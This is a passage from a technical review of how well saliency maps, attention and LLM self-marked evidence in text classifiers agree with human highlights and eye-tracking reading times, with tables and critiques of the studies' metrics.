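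| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.280 | 0.259 |
| Claim checking (FEVER) | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.291 | 0.244 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 0.244 | 0.224 | 0.208 | 0.186 |
| Commonsense questions (CoS-E) | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.513 | 0.357 |

These matches are weak. Even the best map for each dataset covers only 21 percent of the distance from a random score to a perfect one on film reviews, 24 percent on sentence pairs, and 3 to 7 percent on the other three. The classifiers did well on several of these tasks, with an F1 score of 0.97 on film reviews and 0.96 on sentence pairs. The weak matches are partly due to how people highlighted the text. In FEVER and MultiRC, they marked whole sentences as evidence, so a map that picks out the few decisive words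 in the right sentence scores poorly for leaving out the rest.

DeYoung and colleagues find that attention agrees with people better than gradients or LIME do, though in this table attention leads on only three datasets and LIME leads on two. The most striking figures for attention come from the two datasets with the longest documents, where they used a recurrent network without BERT. Attention scored 0.506 on reports of medical trials, compared with 0.014 for random scores, and 0.525 on yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles, compared with 0.074 for random scores. Gradients and LIME did no better than random on either dataset.

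These two results may be an artefact of the measure. Suppose a map gives every word the same score. Its precision-recall curve then has only two points, a precision of 1 at zero recall (set by convention) and a precision of $p$ at full recall, where $p$ is the share of words that people highlighted. If software joins the points with a straight line, the area is

$$\frac{1 + p}{2}.$$

Random scores get an area close to $p$, so $p$ is about 0.014 for the medical reports and 0.074 for the Wikipedia questions. The formula then gives 0.507 and 0.537, very close to what attention scored. When attention is spread over thousands of words, almost all the weights could easily be tied near zero. This explanation is an inference from the published numbers, but the classifiers were also poor at these two tasks (F1 scores of 0.43 and 0.47). These figures are therefore unreliable evidence that attention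 finds what people highlight.

In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) varied both the network and the saliency method. They tested three networks (BERT, a bidirectional recurrent network, and a convolutional network, which detects short word patterns) on film reviews, tweets and sentence pairs. In one pair, the first sentence describes an adult holding a stick and the second an adult walking away empty-handed. People highlighted "holds a stick" and "empty-handed" as the reason for the label "contradiction".

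Their measure is average precision. One goes down the list of words from the highest score to the lowest, at each highlighted word calculates the share of words so far that are highlighted, and averages these shares. In the earlier example about slow service, the model ranks "slow" first and "painfully" third, so the shares are 1 and 2/3 and the average precision is 0.83.

BERT was the most accurate of the three networks, and its maps agreed best with people. Atanasova and colleagues take this as a sign that better models agree more with people. But in their results on sentence pairs, the convolutional network's maps were closer to the highlights than the recurrent network's, even though its F1 score was slightly lower (0.77 against 0.79). Together with the results for the two recurrent networks on Yelp, this suggests that accuracy is a poor guide to agreement when networks differ in design.

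Gradient methods give a separate score to each number in a word's embedding. The seemingly minor choice of how to combine these into one score for the word mattered a great deal. Suppose one word has the scores 0.4 and −0.4, and another has 0.1 and 0.1. Averaging gives 0 and 0.1, so the second word ranks higher. The L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares, gives 0.57 and 0.14, so the first word ranks higher. Gradient methods agreed best with people for BERT when they used the norm, but with averages they did about as badly as maps from networks with random, untrained weights, and sometimes worse.

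The norm can't be negative, so words that count against the label score as high as words that count for it. People marked only words that support the label, yet the norm still matches their highlights better than averaging does. This suggests that highlights coincide with words that have a strong effect in either direction, and that averaging loses most of this signal. It also means that a poor match for BERT may be due more to how someone chose to compute the map than to BERT itself.

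### Language models that mark their own evidence

A simpler way to get a map from a large language model is to ask it which words mattered. Its answer is generated text, so it may not reflect how the model reached the label, but it can be compared with human highlights in the same way. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, did this with Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Mistral, four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). They had each model label a text and, if the label was correct, asked the model to list the words or passages that supported it.

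They measure agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of words that both maps mark or both leave unmarked, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each map's marks were placed at random. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. If two people each mark 11 words of a 50-word review and share six of them, their kappa is 0.42.

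The texts range from single sentences to news articles. The sentences come from film reviews, and one set also exists in Danish and Italian. The news articles average about 945 tokens, and the models had to determine whether a particular sign of forced labour was present. In the last task, the models classified short Wikipedia passages as supporting or refuting a claim about the climate.

| Task | Models' F1 score for labels | Kappa with human highlights |
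|---|---|---|
| Film sentences, English | 0.98–1.00 | about 0.4–0.6 |
| Film sentences, Danish and Italian | 0.84–1.00 | 0.31 to about 0.6 |
| News: abuse of vulnerability | 0.25–0.57 | 0.12–0.17 |
| News: abusive conditions | 0.37–0.60 | 0.19–0.27 |
| News: excessive overtime | 0.60–0.79 | 0.21–0.48 |
| News: physical and sexual violence | 0.65–0.76 | 0.27–0.41 |
| Climate passages | 0.40–0.54 | 0.12–0.24 |

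On film sentences, the models' choices match the human highlights about as closely as the two imagined reviewers match each other. This comparison slightly favors the models, because the human highlights for one set of sentences are averaged over about eight people, which removes individual quirks. Film reviews are also old and widely copied, and Brandl and Eberle warn that these sentences were probably in the models' training data, perhaps even with explanations.

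Agreement is much lower for most of the news articles and for the climate passages. Brandl and Eberle attribute the differences to text length and task difficulty. In the news articles, agreement also depends heavily on clear keywords. People who marked evidence of excessive overtime often chose words such as "hours" and "day", and for violence they chose "sexual" and "violence". Abuse of vulnerability has no such keywords, and the words people marked most often for it, such as "workers" and "labour", occur throughout the collection.

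On 100 of the long articles, which two annotators both marked, their highlights had an intersection over union of 0.73. This is a different measure from kappa, but it suggests strong agreement. It is another case where people still agree with one another on long texts but models no longer match their highlights well. On the climate passages, however, pairs of people reached an average kappa of only 0.36, so the best model's 0.24 is not as poor as it looks.

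Accuracy and agreement with people did not always go together here either. Mistral labelled the Danish film sentences with an F1 score of 0.96, almost as high as for English, but its kappa with the Danish highlights was only 0.32. Gemma 3 had the lowest F1 score of all the models for three of the four forced-labour signs, but agreed with people best overall. The models marked evidence only after giving a correct label, so these kappas also leave out the texts they mislabelled.

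Larger models seem to focus more on the words that people highlight. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, on the film reviews and sentence pairs from DeYoung and colleagues' benchmark. They asked each model to change a text as little as possible so that the model's own label would flip, then computed what share of the edits fell inside human highlights. This share rose with model size (correlation 0.78), as did the share of edited texts whose label actually flipped (correlation 0.87).

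Their score measures only precision. A model that changes only "wonderful" to "terrible" gets a perfect score if people highlighted "wonderful", even if they also highlighted twenty other words. That is reasonable for edits that are meant to be small, but it means the scores can't be compared with a kappa or an AUC. The prompt also affects the result. When Kalyvas and colleagues told the models to name the key evidence first and then edit it, more edits fell inside the highlights but fewer of them flipped the label.

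### Self-marked words and saliency scores from the same model

The words a model marks as important can be compared directly with its saliency scores, because both come from the same model and text. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for two Gemma models and Llama 3, which have 2 to 8 billion parameters. In one task, the models sorted 200 food recall titles by type of hazard, such as allergens or foreign bodies. The researchers then asked each model for the most important phrases, as many as experts had marked, and computed the Pearson correlation between the model's choice and the experts' choice for each title.

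Both the self-marked phrases and gradient times input had a clear positive correlation with the experts' choices. A score that combines attention weights with gradients was also positively correlated in Llama 3. On this task, people could have found much the same words using either the self-marked phrases or gradient times input.

This is an easy test of agreement, though, because the titles average 95 characters and contain only one or two important words each. The models were also bad at the classification itself, with F1 scores between 0.30 and 0.36, so they could evidently identify the right phrase without assigning it to the right category.

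On long news articles, people's highlights differ from the models' maps. Brandl and Eberle compared the highlights with passages the models marked themselves and with scores from layer-wise relevance propagation. In each map, they looked at the words whose removal affected the output most. Function words such as "the" and "of" made up 34 to 39 percent of these words for people, 35 to 38 percent for the models' marked passages and only 12 to 25 percent for relevance propagation. People tended to mark words that describe the victims and their lives, such as "poverty" and "pregnant". The passages the models marked included more figures, places and institutions. Relevance propagation often picked out isolated names and publishing details, such as "Reuters" and "CNN".

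The passages that models marked themselves resemble people's highlights partly because of their format. The models had to return parts of the text, as the annotators did, and a phrase includes its function words. Relevance propagation scores each token separately, so it can leave those words out. Brandl and Eberle didn't compute a kappa between the relevance scores and the highlights, so their evidence shows the kinds of words in each, but not how many individual words match.

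The highest relevance scores often went to tokens that weren't part of the article, such as the special marker that opens every input to the model. Brandl and Eberle explain that the model needs these tokens for its internal processing. The annotators couldn't have highlighted them because they never saw them. Anyone comparing the scores with people's highlights would have to remove these tokens and rank only the article's words before concluding that the two differ.

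## Do classifiers focus on the words that people look at longest?

People highlight words after they have chosen a label, but an eye tracker records where they look while they read. Brandl and colleagues compared models with 12 readers from ZuCo, a public eye-tracking dataset of single sentences. These people read 400 sentences from film reviews for sentiment classification and 407 from Wikipedia for relation extraction, which means identifying how two things in a sentence are related (a person and an employer, for instance).

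Zhao, Zhang and Zhang (2022) report in *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* that readers in the sentiment task had to rate the film for only 47 of the 400 sentences. So for much of the time, the readers may have read as they would have without a task.

Brandl and colleagues computed maps from three pre-trained transformers (BERT, RoBERTa and T5), using both the average attention of the last layer and attention flow. They also trained two much smaller networks from scratch on each task, one convolutional and one with self-attention. They scored words for these networks using layer-wise relevance propagation.

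Brandl and colleagues used two task-free baselines, word frequency and the E-Z Reader, a program psychologists designed to simulate eye movements. The program combines assumptions about reading, such as how far the eye usually jumps, with estimates of how predictable each word is from the few words before it. They ran it 1,000 times and averaged the simulated fixation times. The table gives the Spearman correlation with readers' total reading times, computed for each sentence and then averaged.

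| Map | Sentiment | Relation extraction |
|---|---|---|
| E-Z Reader | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Word frequency | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| BERT, attention flow | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, attention flow | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| T5, attention flow | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| RoBERTa, attention flow | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Small self-attention network, relevance | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Convolutional network, relevance | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| RoBERTa, last-layer attention | 0.21 | 0.10 |
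| BERT, last-layer attention | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| T5, last-layer attention | 0.07 | 0.19 |

BERT's attention flow matches reading times well, while its last-layer attention hardly matches them. Brandl and colleagues also picked, for each sentence, the last-layer head that matched the readers best. This favors last-layer attention, because even the best of 12 random orderings of a 20-word sentence would have a correlation with reading times of about 0.37 on average. The chosen heads still generally did worse than attention flow.

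### Early layers match reading times better than late ones

In Brandl and colleagues' results, flow from BERT's first layer alone has correlations of 0.63 for sentiment and 0.60 for relation extraction, about the same as flow through all 12 layers. The improvement over last-layer attention may therefore come from using the early layers, with little gained by tracing attention through the rest. This explanation is simpler than their conclusion that a map has to follow attention through all the layers to compete with the E-Z Reader.

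Two other results fit this explanation. In *A Cross-lingual Comparison of Human and Model Relative Word Importance*, Morger, Brandl and colleagues found that first-layer attention, attention flow and gradient-based saliency all correlate strongly with eye-tracking data in German, Dutch, English and Russian. And the small self-attention network, which applies attention directly to the vectors of single words, does much better when Brandl and colleagues use its attention weights instead of its relevance scores. The weights correlate with reading times at 0.54 and 0.61, and the second figure equals the correlation for BERT's attention flow.

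In the first layer, the vector at each position still mainly represents one word. Attention there can easily reflect properties of that word, such as how common it is, but it can't yet reflect much of the sentence's meaning.

Fine-tuning did not change how well BERT's flow matched reading times. Brandl and colleagues relate this to earlier findings that fine-tuning changes mostly the later layers. They also note that flow hardly depends on which layer it starts from, because the smallest weight on each path limits the flow along it. Fine-tuned BERT could therefore have learned to put more weight on "wonderful" in its last layers without changing the flow much. This makes the unchanged correlation weak evidence about whether learning the task makes a model focus more like a reader.

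### How much of the match is word frequency?

On the sentiment sentences, word frequency alone matches reading times as well as BERT's flow does, and the E-Z Reader matches them slightly better. On relation extraction, BERT's flow clearly beats frequency, by 0.61 to 0.46. Names may explain part of this difference, since Wikipedia sentences contain many of them and a frequency list scores names very high because they are rare. Brandl and colleagues found that frequency overestimated names in this way on the film reviews.

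Two maps can have similar correlations with reading times for the same reason or for different reasons. A partial correlation separates these cases by estimating how well flow would match reading times if frequency were held constant:

$$r_{hm \cdot f} = \frac{r_{hm} - r_{hf}\, r_{mf}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{hf}^2)(1 - r_{mf}^2)}}.$$

Here $h$ stands for reading times, $m$ for the model's flow and $f$ for frequency. For sentiment, $r_{hm}$ is 0.63 and $r_{hf}$ is 0.64. If flow and frequency had a correlation of 0.5, the partial correlation between flow and reading times, controlling for frequency, would be 0.47, so flow would add a lot to what frequency predicts. If they had a correlation of 0.9, it would be only 0.16. Flow can therefore correlate highly with reading times whether or not it adds much beyond frequency, so researchers need to report the partial correlation too.

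Much of the match seems crude. When Brandl and colleagues looked at one part of speech at a time in the film reviews, the correlation between attention flow and reading times was only 0.12 for proper nouns and 0.16 for both nouns and verbs. The overall correlation of about 0.6 must come largely from differences between word classes. Readers spend little time on words like "the" and "of", so a map can correlate well with reading times just by giving such words low scores. Suppose a sentence has five function words and five content words, and a reader spends longer on every content word than on any function word. A map that gives all content words one score and all function words a lower one has a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with the reading times, even though it gives "wonderful" and "waiter" the same score.

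Readers look longer at long words partly because there is more to see, but a transformer receives each token as a number in its vocabulary and has no direct information about the word's width on the screen. Brandl and colleagues list this as a limit of transformers as models of reading. Word length can still indirectly raise the match between people and classifiers, because long words tend to be rare.

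BERT and the other transformers also match readers better on words that are easy to predict from the preceding words. On the least predictable words, the E-Z Reader still correlates with reading times at 0.3 to 0.4. In the film reviews, the transformers have a higher correlation than the E-Z Reader only on the most predictable words.

### Saliency scores and reading times

An earlier study of ordinary reading used gradients rather than attention flow to map which words matter to a model. It hid each word of a sentence in turn, had a pre-trained model predict it, and added up the gradients for all the other words. These saliency scores correlated strongly with reading times, while the model's attention did not. Wu, Bolliger and colleagues (2024), in *An Eye Opener Regarding Task-Based Text Gradient Saliency*, object that this procedure doesn't resemble reading, because a reader sees the whole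 sentence once, while the model is given an incomplete version of it once for each word.

Wu and colleagues therefore had the models do the readers' tasks. They took the gradient of the output for the correct label with respect to each word in the ZuCo sentences. They did this for models with random weights, after pre-training, and after fine-tuning on the task. Besides BERT and RoBERTa, they tested decoders such as GPT-2, a forerunner of today's chatbots. The table shows average Spearman correlations with reading times for four of their seven models.

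| | Random weights | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: | | | |
| BERT, base | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| BERT, large | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| RoBERTa | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| GPT-2, large | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Relation extraction: | | | |
| BERT, base | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| BERT, large | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| RoBERTa | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| GPT-2, large | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

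With gradients, unlike with attention flow, fine-tuning usually raises the match. Wu and colleagues stress this result and conclude that it is important for the model's task to match the reader's. But the gain is small, averaging about 0.03 for sentiment and 0.05 for relation extraction across all seven models. Pre-training adds several times as much, and most of the match is there before the model has learned any of the labels. On sentiment, even the best fine-tuned model's 0.61 is no higher than the 0.64 that Brandl and colleagues found for word frequency on the same sentences.

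The correlation of 0.61 is with the average of 12 readers. The same model's correlation with single readers averages 0.41, and it was no higher for readers who did better at the task. If the formula given earlier for averaging readers roughly holds here, these two figures imply that the correlation between any two readers is about 0.40. BERT's saliency scores would then match a typical reader about as well as a second reader does, but so would word frequency, at about 0.43. A model can therefore match one person's reading times as well as another person's do without weighing any word for the task.

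### The words that readers and a sentiment classifier share

Zhao and colleagues asked how many of the words a sentiment classifier weights most are also the words readers look at longest. They used ZuCo and a second dataset, ETSA-II, in which seven people read 392 film-related sentences and labelled each one as positive or negative. Their classifier applies additive attention directly to word vectors, with no recurrent layer in between, so each attention weight belongs to a single word. This simpler design performs somewhat worse than BERT, with F1 scores of 0.66 on ZuCo and 0.79 on ETSA-II, compared with 0.73 and 0.85 for BERT.

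Zhao and colleagues compared the four words with the highest attention in each sentence with the four that had the highest eye-tracking values. About 50 percent were the same on ZuCo and about 40 percent on ETSA-II. Words chosen by random attention scores overlapped less with the eye-tracking words. But the overlap expected by chance is quite high on this measure. If one of the two sets is random, it is $4/n$ for a sentence of $n$ words. That is 20 percent for 20 words and 57 percent for seven, the length of their printed example, "the film often achieves a mesmerizing poetry".

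Random scores are also too weak a baseline. Suppose ten words of a 20-word sentence are function words, and the classifier and the readers both choose their top four only from the other ten. Even if their choices were unrelated, they would share 40 percent of them on average. The overlap on ETSA-II could arise largely because neither the classifier nor the readers focus on words like "the" and "of". Comparing the attention weights with word frequency would test this.

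Zhao and colleagues averaged the absolute values of Spearman's coefficient across sentences, which makes their correlations harder to use. A sentence counts as strong agreement even if the classifier and the readers rank its words in opposite order. This is why random attention has a "correlation" of 0.22 with the classifier's attention on ZuCo and 0.20 on ETSA-II. For sentences of about 17 words, unrelated rankings would give an average of about 0.20.

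The parts of speech are more informative. Zhao and colleagues divided the share of each part of speech among the top words by its share of the sentence, so a value of 1 means no preference. For the top four words, with total reading time as the eye-tracking measure, they found:

| | ZuCo, classifier | ZuCo, readers | ETSA-II, classifier | ETSA-II, readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 1.66 | 1.94 | 2.51 | 1.66 |
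| Adverbs | 1.05 | 1.47 | 1.90 | 1.27 |
| Nouns | 1.59 | 1.48 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Verbs | 1.43 | 1.21 | 1.13 | 1.28 |

Both the classifier and the readers favour adjectives, which often carry the sentiment. Zhao and colleagues conclude that attention, like human reading, focuses on important words. But on ETSA-II, where people had to label every sentence, the classifier favours adjectives and adverbs much more strongly than the readers do. Its attention goes mostly to words that help with the label, while people still have to read the rest of the sentence to understand it.

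### Useful words and long looks

Brandl and colleagues tested which rankings of the words are most useful for classification. Using input reduction, they added words from highest score to lowest and recorded the probability that a fine-tuned BERT gave to the correct label. A ranking does well if the probability rises after only a few words.

The relevance scores of the two small networks did best on both tasks, ahead of every transformer's attention flow. On sentiment, human reading times did about as well as the E-Z Reader's simulated times. On relation extraction, human reading times were second only to the small networks' scores. Adding words in order of their probability in the British National Corpus did worse than adding them at random, presumably because words such as "the" came first.

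The small networks therefore found the most useful words, although their relevance scores matched reading times less well than attention flow did. Last-layer averages matched reading times least. The convolutional network is the clearest case, because Brandl and colleagues chose the settings of its relevance method to maximise the correlation with readers, but the correlation still reached only 0.26 on sentiment and 0.18 on relation extraction. On sentiment, the network's scores tended to rank adjectives first, while the other methods more often ranked nouns first.

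Brandl and colleagues fed every ordering to the same fine-tuned BERT, so the test shows only which words help BERT find the correct label. It doesn't show whether the convolutional network's map identifies the words that network relied on, or whether readers relied on the words they looked at longest.

Brandl and colleagues suggest that the small networks do well because their maps concentrate on a few words. They measure this with entropy,

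$$H = -\sum_i m_i \log_2 m_i ,$$

for scores $m_i$ that add up to 1. If a map spreads its scores evenly over $k$ words, $2^H$ equals $k$, so $2^H$ can serve as the effective number of words in any map. On the sentiment sentences, the small self-attention network has an entropy of 2.16 bits, or about 4 words. The convolutional network's 2.93 bits correspond to about 8 words, human reading times to 11 and BERT's flow to 12. A completely even map would have 17.

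Concentration can't be the direct cause, because the test adds words one at a time and uses only their ranking by score. Squaring BERT's flow scores repeatedly, until nearly all of the total fell on four words, wouldn't change the result. Brandl and colleagues also offer a more convincing explanation, which is that the small networks learned only the task, while the transformers and the readers bring general habits of processing language to it. Readers who wanted only the label could skip most of a sentence, but people don't seem to read that way.

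### Does a model succeed where its attention resembles gaze?

If the words people look at longest aren't the most useful ones, a model might not need to resemble readers to do well. Sood, Tannert and colleagues (2020) studied this for question answering in *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension*. They recorded 23 native English speakers reading 32 film plots of 200 to 250 words. Both the readers and the models had to answer a question about the plot by choosing from five options.

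Sood and colleagues tested the nine best versions each of an LSTM (a type of recurrent network), a convolutional network, and XLNet (a large pre-trained transformer). For every plot, they counted how many of each network's nine versions answered correctly and computed the KL divergence between the versions' attention and the readers' gaze. They correlated the two measures across the 32 plots. Since a lower divergence means a closer match, a negative correlation means that more versions answered correctly on plots where their attention was closer to the readers' gaze.

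| | Accuracy of the nine combined | Correlation of divergence with success |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 84% | −0.73 |
| Convolutional network | 83% | −0.72 |
| XLNet | 91% | −0.16 |

The relationship between similarity to human attention and performance is strong for the LSTM and the convolutional network, but it isn't statistically significant for XLNet, the most accurate model. Sood and colleagues conclude that this similarity doesn't guarantee the best performance and that researchers shouldn't force every type of model to imitate human attention.

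The contrast is less informative than it looks, because the XLNet versions made almost no errors. Sood and colleagues write that all nine always answered correctly. There must have been a few errors, since otherwise no correlation could be computed, but accuracy varied very little, which left little for the divergence to correlate with. XLNet's attention could have been closely related to its success on harder questions, and testing it on these 32 plots wouldn't have revealed that.

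The way Sood and colleagues chose the plots has the opposite effect on the other two networks, making a correlation easier to find. They picked 16 hard plots, on which most of the LSTM and convolutional versions had failed, and 16 easy ones, on which most had succeeded. If success were scored only as easy or hard, and every easy plot had a lower divergence than every hard one, Spearman's coefficient would be −0.87 even with no further relationship within either set.

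Different people also read the two sets. The gaze data for the easy plots come from five new participants and those for the hard plots come from the first group, so part of the correlation may reflect differences between the readers. Comparing plots within each set would remove both problems.

Sood and colleagues also found that the LSTM's attention was significantly closer to gaze than XLNet's. But for XLNet they took the largest attention weights from the last layer, and Brandl and colleagues found that last-layer attention matched readers' gaze poorly in other transformers, so an early layer of XLNet might have matched better. Wu and colleagues likewise attribute the conflicting findings about transformers to differences in how researchers extract the weights.

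### How the reader's goal changes the comparison

Forty-eight of the Wikipedia sentences in ZuCo appear twice, once for relation extraction and once for reading without a task, so the effect of the task can be seen on identical text. Readers' average times in the two conditions correlate at 0.72, which suggests that the task changed how they read, but not drastically. Brandl and colleagues compared each map with both sets of reading times.

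| Map | Ordinary reading | Relation extraction |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, attention flow | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, attention flow | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Word frequency | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| E-Z Reader | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| RoBERTa, attention flow | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| T5, attention flow | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, last-layer attention | 0.15 | 0.23 |

BERT's attention flow matches ordinary reading better than task reading, even after BERT has been trained on the task. Brandl and colleagues infer that attention flow captures the statistics of natural reading but not how a task changes reading. The reading times for relation extraction may also have been noisier, which would lower every correlation by a similar proportion. The correlations in the first six rows do all fall, by between 6 and 16 percent. Those for last-layer attention rise, which noise alone wouldn't explain, but they are low and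 there are only 48 sentences.

A stronger test needs a task that affects reading more, and controls for everything about a word that affects reading time even without the task. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2021) come closest in *Human Attention during Goal-directed Reading Comprehension Relies on Task Optimization*, which again uses question answering. Chinese university students with good English saw a question, read a passage of 117 to 456 words, and then chose one of four answers. Each of the 800 passages had 25 readers. The students earned more for answering quickly and nothing for a wrong answer, so they had good reason to look for the information they needed to answer the question.

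Zou and colleagues had other people mark up to five words in each passage that were relevant to the question. They kept a set of marked words only if another person could answer the question from those words alone. A word's relevance is the share of the remaining sets that contain it.

The model maps came from BERT and two close relatives, ALBERT and RoBERTa. The summary position in each model gives every word 144 attention weights, one per head. Zou and colleagues used linear regression to predict reading time from these weights. For pre-trained models, the predictions correlated at about 0.5 with the actual times. Fine-tuning on the task raised the correlation for questions about details, but not for questions about a passage as a whole, such as its theme or title.

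The next step was to remove the influence of basic features of the text. One first predicts the reading time $h_i$ of each word from these features alone,

$$h_i = \beta_0 + \sum_k \beta_k x_{ik} + e_i ,$$

where $x_{ik}$ is the value of feature $k$ for word $i$ and regression sets the coefficients $\beta_k$. The residual $e_i$ is the part of the reading time that the features don't explain, and one tests whether the model's attention can predict this residual. The features were the word's position on the screen, its length, its frequency and its surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of its probability given the context. The correlation fell from about 0.5 to about 0.3. When Zou and colleagues also removed the influence of relevance to the question, it fell to about 0.2 but remained statistically significant.

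So word length and frequency don't fully explain the match in this study, and part of the remainder is related to the task. The size of the match is harder to interpret. The regression uses human reading times to decide how to combine the 144 weights, so a good prediction shows that the weights together contain information about reading time, but not that any one of them closely follows it from word to word. Comparing these predictions with those from an older recurrent model is also unfair, because that model, whose correlation with reading times was only about 0.1, had just one weight per word. The comparison between pre-trained and fine-tuned models is fairer, since both have 144 weights.

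Zou and colleagues confirmed the influence of the goal by having another group read 96 of the passages before seeing the question. This group read about 225 words per minute, while a comparable group who saw the question first read the same passages at 298. They also spent no extra time on the relevant words once the basic features were taken into account, and fine-tuned models predicted their reading times no better than pre-trained ones. Native English speakers who saw the question first did look longer at relevant words, but the effect was weaker than for the Chinese students. Zou and colleagues suggest that skilled readers process an easy text so efficiently that they need little extra time for the relevant parts.

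A word's length, frequency and surprisal influenced how long people looked at it the first time, while its relevance to the question mainly influenced how often they returned to it. The models' layers differed in a similar way. Attention in the shallow layers reflected basic features of the words in both pre-trained and fine-tuned models, while attention in the deep layers reflected relevance to the question only after fine-tuning.

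This helps explain why last-layer attention correlates only weakly with total reading time. If the last layer mostly reflects the task, and the task has only a small effect on native speakers' total reading time, the two will hardly match. Total reading time combines first looks at a word with later returns to it, so it can obscure the part of reading that depends most on the goal. Comparing deep layers with rereading would better test whether a model and a person focus on the same words for a particular task.

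### Larger language models and chatbot answers

Decoders also make it possible to control for surprisal, which can be computed directly from their next-word predictions. Readers tend to slow down at words that a decoder gives a low probability, so a match between its attention and reading times could just reflect surprisal. *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times* (2022) tests this for reading without a classification task, and finds that measures of GPT-2's attention improve predictions of reading times even after accounting for surprisal. The evidence is limited to English and to native speakers.

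*OASST-ETC Dataset* compares people's total reading times for the words in chatbot answers with the attention those words get from every attention head in transformers of different designs. These readers are judging a reply, not sorting a text into fixed categories, so even a close match wouldn't show that a classifier and a person rely on the same words to choose a label. The answers are also longer than ZuCo's single sentences and were generated by a language model. If they consist largely of predictable words, they may favour transformers, which matched readers of the film reviews best on such words.

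## Do highlights and eye movements agree with each other?

A model and a person may seem to focus on different words because the human record is wrong about what the person relied on. One way to test this is to compare two human records of the same text. If people highlight some words and look longest at others, at least one record is an incomplete guide to which words mattered to them, and no model can match both closely. For Pearson's coefficient, the limit is exact. If highlights and reading times have a correlation of zero with each other, a model's correlations $a$ and $b$ with the two must satisfy

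$$a^2 + b^2 \le 1.$$

A model that reaches 0.8 with highlights can then reach at most 0.6 with reading times. But another model could still reach 0.7 with both, so disagreement between highlights and reading times can't alone explain why a model matches neither.

### Gaze and highlights on polite and rude texts

De Langis and Kang recorded the eye movements of 20 people reading 90 tweets, film reviews and forum posts of about 22 words each. Each text is polite, impolite, positive or negative. In an existing dataset, three other people per text had highlighted the words that contribute to its style.

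De Langis and Kang used surprise to separate attention to style from everything else that affects reading time. People read the texts in nine blocks of ten. Before each block, a screen showed the style and source to expect, such as polite tweets. Eight of the ten texts matched this description and two didn't. The researchers assumed that someone expecting politeness would linger on the words that make a tweet rude. Other people read the same tweet expecting rudeness, and subtracting their reading times should remove most of the effect of word length and frequency, because the words are identical.

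The readers never had to choose a label. De Langis and Kang wanted them to read naturally, and worried that someone deciding whether a text is polite would also look for signs of rudeness. This makes sense for studying style, but the gaze and the highlights come from different people doing different tasks, which may explain some of the disagreement.

If every map marks half the text areas, neither the overlap of gaze with each of the other two maps (0.26 to 0.31) nor the three-way overlap (0.05 to 0.06) is higher than chance. De Langis and Kang don't make this comparison in the paper, but they do write that their median cut-off gives every map the same number of salient areas.

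Highlights are the most likely exception. If most areas had no highlights, the median would be zero, and the salient areas would be the ones that at least one person marked. If those made up 30 percent of the areas, the overlap expected by chance would be 0.23 for highlights and gaze, and 0.09 for all three maps. The reported overlap between highlights and gaze would then be slightly above chance, but the three-way overlap would still be below it.

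De Langis and Kang also found text that was salient in both the gaze and the gradients but not in the highlights. They suggest that language models may share some automatic aspects of human reading that people don't report. But chance alone would also produce such text. If the gaze, gradients and highlights each marked a random half of the areas, an eighth of all areas, on average, would be marked by the first two but not by the highlights.

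The individual examples are more informative than the overlap. In "thank you for your kind comment", the annotators highlighted only "thank you", while the readers' gaze settled on "your kind comment". Annotators consistently highlighted "please", but it didn't reliably attract readers' gaze. Highlights contained proportionally more adjectives, while gaze maps contained proportionally more verbs and adverbs. Readers also spent a long time on names, usernames and film titles.

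The highlights and eye movements for the thank-you message could both be accurate, because a word can decide a reader's judgement and still take almost no time to read. "Thank you" is the clearest sign of politeness in the sentence, and readers recognise the set phrase at a glance.

Surprise made people look longer, but only slightly. De Langis and Kang fitted a statistical model to the total reading times and reported a t-value for each factor (the estimated effect divided by its uncertainty). The t-value was 2.4 for surprise, compared with 31.9 for the length of the text area and −18.2 for its frequency. This analysis also covers only whether surprised readers spent longer on the text, not whether they spent the extra time on the words that carry the style. De Langis and Kang acknowledge that it is hard to say definitively whether the effect is tied to style.

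Each text also had only four surprised readers on average, since the 20 people each read 18 unexpected texts. Subtracting the control times from the average of so few people removes much of the stable part of the signal and leaves a lot of noise, which would push any correlation with highlights towards zero. The near-zero correlations are therefore weak evidence that gaze and highlights have nothing in common.

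De Langis and Kang also tested whether highlights or eye movements are more useful to a model. They gave GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, some example texts with the important words listed, and asked it to classify a new text. With four examples, it was right 95 percent of the time without any listed words, 94 percent with highlighted words and about 96 percent with the words people had looked at longest. GPT-3 was already so accurate without the lists that the test couldn't show which kind was more useful.

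### Webcam gaze and marked answers

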